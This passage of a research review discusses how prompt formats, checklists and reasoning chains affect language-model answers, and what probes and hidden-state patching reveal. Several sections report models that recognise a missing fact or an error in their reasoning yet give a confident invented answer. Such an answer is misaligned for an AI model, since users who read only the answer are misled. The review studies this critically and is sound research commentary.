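GPT-5 solved 31 fewer problems, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. GPT-4o solved only four more, in a single run, so the evidence that the effect reversed is weaker than the evidence that GPT-5 was harmed. Khan's examples also call for some caution, because one reply listed as a free-form error reached the right answer.

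This is an unusually direct case of a prompt making a model set aside knowledge it has, because the prompt includes an instruction to do so. It provides little evidence about the effect of structure itself, since both prompts asked for step-by-step work and the ban on common sense probably caused the harm.

### Does a required checklist decide the answer?

Wu and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fill in a required step and then answer without using it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* by editing what models had written.

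The researchers chose four tasks in which the model produces an intermediate structure and a fixed rule turns it into a decision. Models filled in a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, answered sub-questions about a claim, wrote a query to check a statement against a table, or traced a program's variables line by line. Suppose a rubric has items worth 4, 3 and 1 points, and the model marks the first two as met and awards 7. The researchers change the second item to "not met" and ask for the grade again. A model that adds up the rubric now awards 4, while one that grades the student's answer directly may still award 7.

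The table averages the results for 12 open models and gives the share of decisions that followed from the structure.

| Task | Model's own structure | Edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Claim checklist | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which is roughly 18 to 24 points on three tasks and 7 on the table queries. They interpret it as a sign that models only appear to rely on their own structures. But the last column can never exceed the first, because it requires the model to succeed twice. A model that always used the rubric but added wrongly 20% of the time would score 80% in the first column and about 64% in the last.

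The first two columns are a fairer comparison. Editing the rubric lowered agreement by only about 6 points, and agreement rose for table queries. The drops for claims and program traces are more convincing. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the output implied by its own trace 74% of the time, but the one implied by an edited trace only 17% of the time. The model probably worked out the result from the code instead.

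When the edit introduced an error, a model that ignored it gave the correct output. The model was relying on what it could work out for itself and disregarding the scaffold, which is the opposite of ignoring what it internally represents. Corrections are a better test of whether a scaffold helps, because following them improves the answer. Models generally followed corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors, so a doctor who corrects a model's checklist can't assume that the conclusion will change.

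Telling models to trust the structure above everything else had inconsistent effects. It helped Qwen3-8B with the rubric but hurt it with claims. Having the model pass its structure to a program that applied the rule did work, reducing the difference between the first and last columns to below 3 points in most cases. This is a practical fix, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to rely on its checklist, because the model only had to copy the checklist out.

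### What the hidden states add

Lower accuracy under a format does not by itself show that a model ignored something it represented internally. GPT-4o scored 17% with the answer-only schema, but hard competition problems usually take intermediate steps, so a model that has to answer at once has probably never computed the answer. A reply that runs into a token limit also counts as wrong, whatever the model represented. The studies of JSON, restrictive rules and checklists measured only outputs, so their results can't distinguish a model that ignored the answer from one that never computed it or ran out of tokens.

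Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compared hidden states in fixed and free-form reasoning, but they looked for the reasoning step rather than the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve maths problems under the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and trained probes to recognise which step was about to begin. They then applied the same probes to replies written without a required format. At the best layer for each step, the probes were 83% to 93% accurate, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

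The model used "Step" headings in 64.5% of the free-form replies, which would make the transfer easy. But accuracy stayed above 84% when Sun and colleagues kept only replies in other formats, such as plain paragraphs. The model seems to track its progress similarly whether or not the prompt fixes the steps. This does not show that it also retains the facts it needs, because a probe can identify the third step even when the reasoning has already missed an important fact.

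*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, tested four small models on programming problems with and without a prefix that asked for step-by-step thinking. In all four, a probe detected the prefix with more than 90% accuracy within the first few layers.

The prefix raised accuracy on one benchmark by 13.4 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points for the instruction-tuned version. The harm disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The probe worked equally well in both small versions, so its success can't explain why reasoning helped one and hurt the other. The probe probably detected little more than the extra words in the prompt. Some of the harm came from longer replies hitting the token limit, but accuracy also fell among replies that stayed within it.

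### Yes/no answers and arrows

Ding and Zhang come closest to showing that an answer format can hide what a model represents. On 80 stories that contradict common sense, their probe was right about 97% of the time, far more often than the yes-or-no answers were. However, they acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the wording of the question.

Ding and Zhang paired each question with one that reversed cause and effect, such as "Does smoking cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause smoking?" A probe could tell the two apart by detecting word order. Some of the reported probe accuracies, such as 99.4%, are impossible with 80 questions but match 159 out of 160. They therefore seem to have scored the probe on both versions of each question and the model's answers on only one. If so, the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy measure performance on different tasks.

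They also ran a stricter test with stories designed to separate direct causation from correlation and from a shared cause. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them when the wording was better controlled.

Comparing answer formats gives evidence that doesn't depend on the probe. When Qwen2.5-7B had to say yes or no to whether one thing caused another, it answered correctly for 26% of the stories that contradict common sense. Its accuracy was 99% when it instead chose between two arrows, one for each causal direction. The correct arrow was always option A, which could have raised its score, but the model did not simply favour A. It chose A only 37.5% of the time when A meant "yes" and B meant "no".

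The model could evidently extract the causal direction from the story and use it in an answer, but it did so in the more structured format and not in free text. On questions about whether one thing "really" causes another, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 11% of the time with a forced yes or no and 10% when it could write freely. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 79%, but Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a rule the model learned from the examples.

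The low yes-or-no scores may also reflect how models interpreted the question. Qwen2.5-72B was right 69% of the time when asked about a cause, 24% when asked about a "real" cause and 100% when offered two arrows. A model could correctly represent a story in which smoking prevents cancer and still answer "no" when asked whether smoking really prevents it, because it is answering about the actual world. The benchmark would count that answer as wrong.

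## Unanswerable questions: noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Some maths problems leave out a fact needed to solve them, and the right response is to say so. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem omits the rate for the first 16 minutes, so nobody can work out the price. A model abstains if it points this out or says "I don't know". Reasoning models often mention the missing rate while thinking, then assume a value and give an exact price.

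The format studies measured only outputs, but with unanswerable questions researchers can compare what a probe recovers, what the model writes in its chain of thought, and what it answers.

### Recognition during the reasoning

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). SUM contains competition problems made unsolvable by, for example, deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the models to think step by step, make no assumptions and answer "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the 284 unanswerable test problems.

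In each model, 60% to 69% of the failed replies reached the 10,000-token limit without giving an answer. In one of these, the model kept returning to an undefined operation, writing that the problem might lack information and then trying another interpretation. The other failed replies ended in an answer based on invented facts.

To test whether the models had recognised the flaw, the researchers interrupted the failed chains at each "wait" or each paragraph break and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the endless chains produced "I don't know" at least once. Many models could also explain the flaw when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that question implies that there is a flaw, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model had already noticed it.

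For the internal test, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on the output of the attention step, a component of the hidden state. They used tokens from the reasoning on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe's prediction at any point was its average output over all tokens so far. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and passed 80% in most models by the end. Over whole chains, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems not used in the probe's training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that such probes transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but not from single questions to conversations.

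The probe may have partly detected the wording of the chain. Many chains contain phrases such as "lacks sufficient information" by the end, which would also explain why accuracy rises.

The scores also cover all problems together, whereas the important ones are those for which the model invented an answer. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of unanswerable problems it flags), gives a lower limit:

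F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so R ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

If the F1 score of 0.879 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on UMWP refers to the unanswerable class, the probe flagged at least 78.4% of the unanswerable problems. The model invented answers to 49.7% of them. At least 28% must therefore be in both groups (78.4 + 49.7 − 100), which means the probe flagged more than half of the problems for which the model invented an answer. On SUM, the same calculation gives a lower limit of zero for all five models, so the probe could have missed every such problem and still had the same F1 score.

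Liu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. When its estimate passed a threshold, they inserted a warning that the question might lack information and a strict instruction to answer "I don't know" if anything was undefined. They also made the model finish early. The table shows the results on SUM.

| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
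|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The warning was essential to the repair. With the early finish alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 26.1% of problems and invented answers more often than with no intervention (33.4% against 27.8%). Because the warning gives the model the probe's finding in words, the repair doesn't show that the model could use the internal signal unaided.

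The result suggests that the probe detects information missing from the answer a model would give if interrupted. When the researchers used an interim answer of "I don't know" to trigger the warning instead of the probe, all five models abstained less often on SUM. They also solved slightly fewer answerable problems, so the probe's advantage didn't come from issuing more warnings indiscriminately.

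### Models trained to reason abstain less

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are maths problems with missing facts, while others involve false premises, unknown answers or outdated information. Two of the models were reasoning versions of ordinary instruction-tuned models. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, but its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the figures were 71% and 43%. The average drop was 24 percentage points, although accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points respectively.

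The reasoning chains expressed uncertainty that the final answers left out. When the language model that scored the replies read the chain as well as the answer, it counted more correct abstentions but also more false ones, especially for s1.1. That model's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, so some of the uncertainty was stylistic. The researchers also added "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which may have encouraged definite answers.

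The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With larger budgets, accuracy improved, but abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on grade-school problems with their context removed. OpenAI's o1 showed no steady decline in abstention as reasoning effort increased. On graduate-level science questions, it abstained correctly 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two maths sets, its rates at the three settings differed by at most 3 percentage points.

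A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in both its training and how much reasoning it writes. Switching thinking mode on and off in one model changes only the written reasoning, and the results are less consistent. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports such a test of 13 models that answered using retrieved documents. Thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. Without documents, 54.6% of the abstentions that thinking removed became denials of the question's premise, and the rest became attempted answers. On medical questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen models abstain slightly less. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested prompts that asked for explicit reasoning about a robot's surroundings. The prompts lowered abstention in models with 8 to 32 billion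 parameters and helped the smallest models only marginally.

Written reasoning thus does not affect abstention consistently. The large drops in abstention in *AbstentionBench* more likely come from what the models learned in training, though the benchmarks differ too much for a precise comparison.

### When the flaw reaches the text but not the answer

*Hidden in Plain Sight* required models to put their step-by-step thoughts in one tagged field and their final answer in another. Each of the 654 requests was paired with an image and had a hidden flaw, such as a missing object or a contradiction. In one, the user asks for the brand of a lipstick on a web page that gives two different brands for it.

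| Model | Free answer notes the flaw | Scaffold: reasoning field notes it | Scaffold: answer field notes it | Required question is about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 96.3% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 28.0% | 13.5% | 94.6% |

GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the flaw more than twice as often as its answer did. The model had put the flaw into words that it could read before answering, yet the answer often left it out. The four open models had almost no gap because their reasoning rarely mentioned the flaw.

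GPT-4o's results with and without the scaffold are not directly comparable, because the scorer judged the whole reply in the free condition but judged the reasoning and answer fields separately under the scaffold. The scaffold seems to halve GPT-4o's success, yet the reasoning field alone did better than the free answer. The scaffold may therefore have moved the warning about the flaw to a different part of the reply without making it rarer. A user who reads both fields would still see the warning, but software that extracts only the answer would lose it.

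The gap also depends on the kind of flaw. For contradictions, o3's reasoning noted the problem in 40.8% of cases and its answer in 5.9%. In the other three categories, the rates for reasoning and answer differed by about one percentage point or less. A request for a brand name invites a short answer, which leaves little room for a caveat.

Another scaffold had the opposite effect. When the prompt required GPT-4o and o3 to ask a clarifying question first, nearly all their questions were about the flaw. When asking was optional, o3 asked in only 13.8% of cases. But every request was flawed, as in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so the test can't detect needless questions.

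*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in text-only reasoning. A language model judged whether each reasoning chain recognised that information was missing. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised it in 52.9% of unanswerable cases and abstained in 21.1%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%.

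The gap explains less than half of Qwen's failures, at least as far as its written reasoning shows. In manual checks, every reply that abstained also identified the flaw, so Qwen noticed the flaw and answered anyway in about 32% of cases. In another 47%, its reasoning never identified the flaw.

### Pressure to answer or a lost signal

One explanation for these failures is that training rewards definite answers so consistently that models give one even after finding a flaw in the question. Another is that models represent the flaw at some point but stop representing it as the reasoning continues.

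Li and Gu's main experiment supports the first. They trained Qwen3 models for ten updates on the payphone problem alone. At each update, the model wrote replies without any instruction to abstain. A frozen copy, told to answer if possible and abstain otherwise, then assigned probabilities to every token in those replies. Training moved the trained model's probabilities towards the copy's, without using an answer key or labels.

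Training raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on 404 unanswerable test questions from 47.0% to 86.1%. In cases where its thinking had identified a flaw in the question, it gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time before training and 4.5% afterwards. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu trained the model on the same problem with the missing rate filled in, abstention was only 45.8%, so the gain depended on leaving that fact out.

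A probe trained on the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well before and after this training, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. This suggests the model learned to act on a flaw it could already detect. But the probe was apparently applied at the end of the thinking phase, and the flaw already appeared in the original model's thinking in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, so the probe may have picked up what the model had already written. The fall from 42.7% to 4.5% is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe.

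Two other papers improved abstention by changing the reward. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewarded models for asking for the missing fact, giving a conditional answer or abstaining, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewarded efficient reasoning. It is less clear which stage of ordinary training creates the pressure to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but that stage had a small effect in the Tülu models, whose developers released a version after each stage. Average abstention fell from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger.

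The failure also occurs before a model has written anything, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5. At the last token of the prompt, they compared the most likely word for starting an answer with the most likely word for starting an abstention:

margin = score of the best answering word − score of the best abstaining word

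A positive margin indicates a preference for answering over abstaining, and its sign matched the model's reply 97.6% of the time. The margin separated unanswerable from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced it to individual model components. Components that push towards answering act mostly in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the preference. The models wrote at most 256 tokens, so these findings apply better to direct answers than to long reasoning.

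Steering provides evidence that the signal is usable. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. One direction in the hidden states separated these questions from answerable ones before the reply began. Steering along that direction made models more or less likely to point out the problem, in proportion to the steering strength, while random directions had no such effect. The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, so models can represent "no answer exists" without triggering the refusals they learned in safety training.

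Some chains may still lose the signal. The rising probe accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study doesn't rule this out, because their probe averaged over all earlier tokens, so a signal that peaked halfway and then faded could still look strong at the end. Longer reasoning budgets lowered abstention in s1.1, but both a lost signal and pressure to answer would predict that. A better test would take chains that name the flaw but end in an invented answer, and apply the probe separately to each token from the naming of the flaw to the answer. A steady score would favour pressure to answer, provided the probe did more than recognise the earlier words about the flaw.

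### Checking before solving

If the pressure to answer is the main problem, requiring the model to judge first whether the question is answerable might relieve it. Gu and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to check whether they had all the information they needed, report anything missing, and otherwise answer briefly. They also trained models to follow a fixed structure called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model examines the question, declares it answerable or unanswerable, and stops immediately if it is unanswerable.

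| Model and method | Recognises the flaw | Abstains | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no intervention | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, checking prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, no intervention | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, checking prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
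| DeepSeek distilled 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The checking prompt roughly tripled abstention in both models and helped them recognise more flawed questions, the opposite of what we would expect if the scaffold hid information. However, it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 to 4 points. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap between recognising a flaw and abstaining, but its training also included worked examples and rewards for correct abstention, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to its structure.

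Much of the prompt's benefit may come from giving the model permission to abstain. Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B to answer if possible and otherwise abstain, without prescribing any steps. This instruction raised the model's abstention rate from 47.0% to 74.8% and left its accuracy on answerable questions almost unchanged, at 90.3%.

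## Failed chains of thought: right answers and error signals in the hidden states

A model can also write a chain of thought that reaches a wrong answer to an answerable problem. Researchers have searched the hidden states of such chains for information that would lead to the right answer and for signs that the reasoning has failed.

### Copying one hidden state out of a failed chain

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. One prompt told the model to reason step by step, and another told it to give only the final number. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with the first prompt and 8.7% with the second, while Qwen solved 89.2% and 19.8%.

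The researchers then combined the two runs:

1. They ran the step-by-step prompt and saved the hidden state of every token in the chain, at every second layer.
2. They ran the direct prompt on the same problem as far as its last token, where the answer is about to begin.
3. They replaced the hidden state there with one saved state from the same layer, let the model continue writing, and checked the final number.

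The researchers repeated the third step for each saved state. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how much fruit he has. In its chain of thought, Llama correctly wrote that the pears were 145% of 200, but then multiplied 200 by 0.145 and got 229 pieces of fruit. When they copied the state of the word "find" at layer 13 into the direct run, the model wrote a new calculation in which it took 45% of 200 to get 90, added 200 to get 290 pears, and reached the right total of 490.

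At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including 205 of the 211 problems where Llama's chain failed. But successful patches were much rarer in failed chains than in correct ones. On average, 12.6% of the patches from a failed chain succeeded, and the median was 8.1%.

Llama's hidden states worked best when taken from the middle or late layers and from early in the chain. The table covers correct and failed chains together.

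| Part of the chain | Patches that succeeded | Model then wrote full reasoning | Model then gave a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 9.8% | 48.6% |

Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote full reasoning and 10.8% when it gave a bare answer. Multiplying the success rates by how often each kind of reply occurred suggests that roughly four fifths of the successful patches led the model to write out at least some working. In most cases, then, the patch helped the model work out the answer again. If the hidden states contained a finished answer, one would expect the late ones to work best and the model to state the number at once.

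### Do thousands of attempts inflate the result?

The 99.5% figure includes every problem recovered by at least one patch. Llama's chains averaged about 170 tokens on these problems, which makes roughly 2,800 patches per problem. If each patch had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the right number, 94% of problems would have at least one success.

One of the paper's examples may be a lucky hit of this kind. James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, and a pack of five costs $3. The correct total is $12. After a patch at layer 3, the model wrote only "12", which is also the older son's age.

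As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each hidden state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches still worked. The success rate fell gradually as they rotated the original state further towards a random direction, so the content of the state evidently matters.

The same control also shows that the 99.5% figure means little. The 100 problems had about 650 successful patches each, and a fifth of that is about 130. Unless that fifth was concentrated in a few problems, random vectors would also have recovered most problems at least once. The control results also don't separate failed chains from correct ones, and most of the patches probably came from correct chains.

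Two other results are harder to attribute to the number of attempts. In failed chains, about one patch in eight succeeded, which is too many for rare accidents. When the model had enough room to write, the best single combination of position and layer recovered 71% to 80% of the problems with one patch each. However, the researchers picked that combination after seeing the results.

That best location was in the first quarter of the chain, and its success rate is close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves when simply asked to reason. A patch from early in the chain may therefore do little more than restart the step-by-step reasoning that the direct prompt had forbidden. The model would then get a second attempt at the problem, which could succeed even if the first chain never contained the solution. Patching in states from a chain about a different problem would test this. If those patches also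 led to right answers, they could only have carried the tendency to reason, but the paper reports no such control.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, made a similar comparison for written chains. Bulut cut the chains of two small models at various points, let the models continue, and compared the results with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. The existing text clearly led to a solution that a fresh attempt could not match in only 1 of 178 combinations of model and problem. For longer chains, continuing usually beat starting again with the same number of tokens, but fresh attempts usually caught up when given more, so the existing reasoning mostly saved tokens. The patching study needs the same kind of comparison, but Bulut did not patch hidden states, so these results do not establish what that study would find.

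### A separate direction for every question

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the patching to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions, including logic puzzles, commonsense questions and film recommendations. On average, 17% of Llama's hidden states and 28% of Qwen's led the direct run to the right answer. They call these states "recovering" and the others "failed".

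These percentages need to be compared with chance, because many of the tasks offer only a few possible answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 51% of Qwen's states were recovering, about the rate expected from random guessing.

A probe distinguished recovering states from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, on questions it had not been trained on. Since early states recover more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. These reached only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

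Next, they tried to correct the direct answers. For each question, they averaged its recovering states (c⁺) and its failed states (c⁻) and combined the two averages:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same, and did this only once, before the model began to answer. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
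|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, average of the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, one average direction per task | 46% | 50% |

With their own directions, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, a tenth as many as with the step-by-step prompt. They correctly answered 64% and 70% of the questions that both ordinary prompts got wrong.

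However, the researchers needed the answer key to build these directions. If the right answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the recovering states are those that make the model answer "true", and their average will tend to do the same. Llama's results on Boolean expressions fit this explanation. Its accuracy was 100% with the question's own direction and 7% with the average failed state, while guessing would give about 50%. A score so far below guessing means that the direction determined the model's answer, and the answer key determined the direction. The travel example illustrates the same danger of taking the sign of a push from the answer key.

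Arithmetic is harder to explain in this way, because a label of "right" or "wrong" does not contain the numerical answer. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama's accuracy rose from almost zero to 82%, compared with 66% for step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote about 55 tokens of working per question. Part of the gain came from a general push to write out steps, since the task's average direction alone raised accuracy to 48%. The rest depended on the individual question, and the answer key helped identify the states from which the model calculated correctly.

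Mehrafarin and Konstas have not found a way to obtain the directions without the key. They trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy did not improve. Their results show that one hidden state can steer a model to the right answer, but not that the model had already identified which state to use.

### Reasoning past a right answer

In some failed chains, the model gives the right answer if interrupted partway through, but a wrong one at the end. *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examined this in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, by interrupting its reasoning at several points and asking for its answer. The researchers used 1,198 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.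 On 179 of them (14.9%), the model gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

Many of these cases could be luck. A model that keeps switching between options on a question it can't solve will sometimes land on the right one. The rate was 28.8% on GPQA and 12.2% on MMLU-Pro, which fits this explanation, because GPQA questions are harder and have fewer options. On a rerun, 46.8% of the affected questions showed the same pattern again, a much higher share than in the comparison groups. Guessing is also a less likely explanation for the roughly one quarter of affected questions where the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 and then lost it.

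*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to identify such cases, which is to sample many continuations from each of several points in a chain and count the answers. Suppose 8 of 10 continuations from the midpoint reach the right answer, but only 2 of 10 do so from near the end. The model has then moved away from an answer it favoured, which a single interrupted reply can't show. The paper calls this an "escape" if the right answer led from the start, and a "failed rescue" if it took the lead later and then lost it. In tests of 16 open models, those with similar accuracy often failed in different ways.

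The LessWrong researchers also tried to stop Gemma before it lost the right answer. They trained probes on hidden states from nine points in each chain, with a different label for each probe:

- Answer flip: the final answer will differ from the current one.
- Future change to wrong: the answer will change, and the final one will be wrong.
- Future loss: the current answer is right and the final one will be wrong.
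- Correctness: the current answer is right.

The answer-flip probe was the most accurate but the least useful for deciding when to stop, because an answer can also change from wrong to right, and stopping then prevents the correction. The future-loss probe worked best because its label describes exactly the cases in which stopping helps. But it raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions that had shown the pattern, where early stopping can help most. Only 8% of its training examples were positive, which may partly explain the poor result.

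### A probe for wrong answers

The future-loss probe needs to detect both the current answer and where the reasoning is heading. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a simpler task, predicting from the hidden state at the end of a finished chain whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 on 200 competition maths problems held out from the probe's training. For the four other models tested on separate problems, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

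When asked, the model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but still express confidence in the answers.

The probe could instead have detected which problems were hard. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A score that depends only on the problem, and gives every attempt at the easy one a higher value, can be compared across all 100 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt:

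- ranked correctly: 9 × 9 = 81 pairs
- ranked wrongly: 1 × 1 = 1 pair
- tied, because both attempts are at the same problem: 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 pairs
- AUROC = (81 + 18 / 2) / 100 = 0.90

The score reaches 0.90 without using anything the model wrote, although it can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same problem. Bulut expresses this as a general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

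Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. If a study uses one chain per problem, λ is zero and the result reflects only comparisons between problems. Bulut used 192,000 chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to test how much difficulty alone could explain. Scoring each chain by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a chain. At the fourth token, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but only 0.496 within them.

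Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong chains for the same problems. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong chains and 0.28 for right ones, with a reported standardised difference of 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B it would be about 0.54. The probe therefore seems to detect something about the particular attempt, but much less than 0.95 suggests.

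The paper's evidence that the text does not reveal the error has a similar weakness. A probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step reached 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step reached 0.59. But the hidden state also reflects the question, which the text classifier apparently did not use, so some of the gap may come from the question's difficulty rather than from an error missing from the text.

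### Diagnostic and causal signals

A signal in the hidden states is diagnostic if reading it helps predict how a run will end, and causal if changing it changes how the run ends. Yuan and colleagues compare a diagnostic signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. They tried four ways of using their error signal to improve answers and concluded that it is diagnostic but not causal. The four tests vary widely in how well they support that conclusion.

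Steering is the most relevant. The researchers subtracted the part of each hidden state that lay along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − α (h · w) w, where w has length 1

Setting α = 1 removes the component along the error direction entirely. Accuracy rose only from 53% to 55% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 60% to 61% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the error direction seems to have little influence on whether the model answers correctly. By contrast, Ding and Zhang's erasure removed nearly all of the difference they were studying.

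However, a probe's weights also cancel out noise, so they don't necessarily point along the actual difference between the two classes. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a typical cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.3 between the weights and that difference in their own probes. If the error probe is similar, removing its direction may have left much of the error signal in place.

In the second test, the model wrote 12 answers to each problem and the researchers chose the one with the lowest error score.

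| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible choice | 88% | 91% |

In this test, the probe is poor at distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem, as we would expect if it mostly detects how hard the problem is. The test changes no hidden states, so it can't show whether the signal is causal.

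In the third test, the researchers asked the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, while revising only the wrong ones raised it by 1 point. Even a perfect error detector would have helped very little, because these models could rarely find the right answer when told that theirs was wrong.

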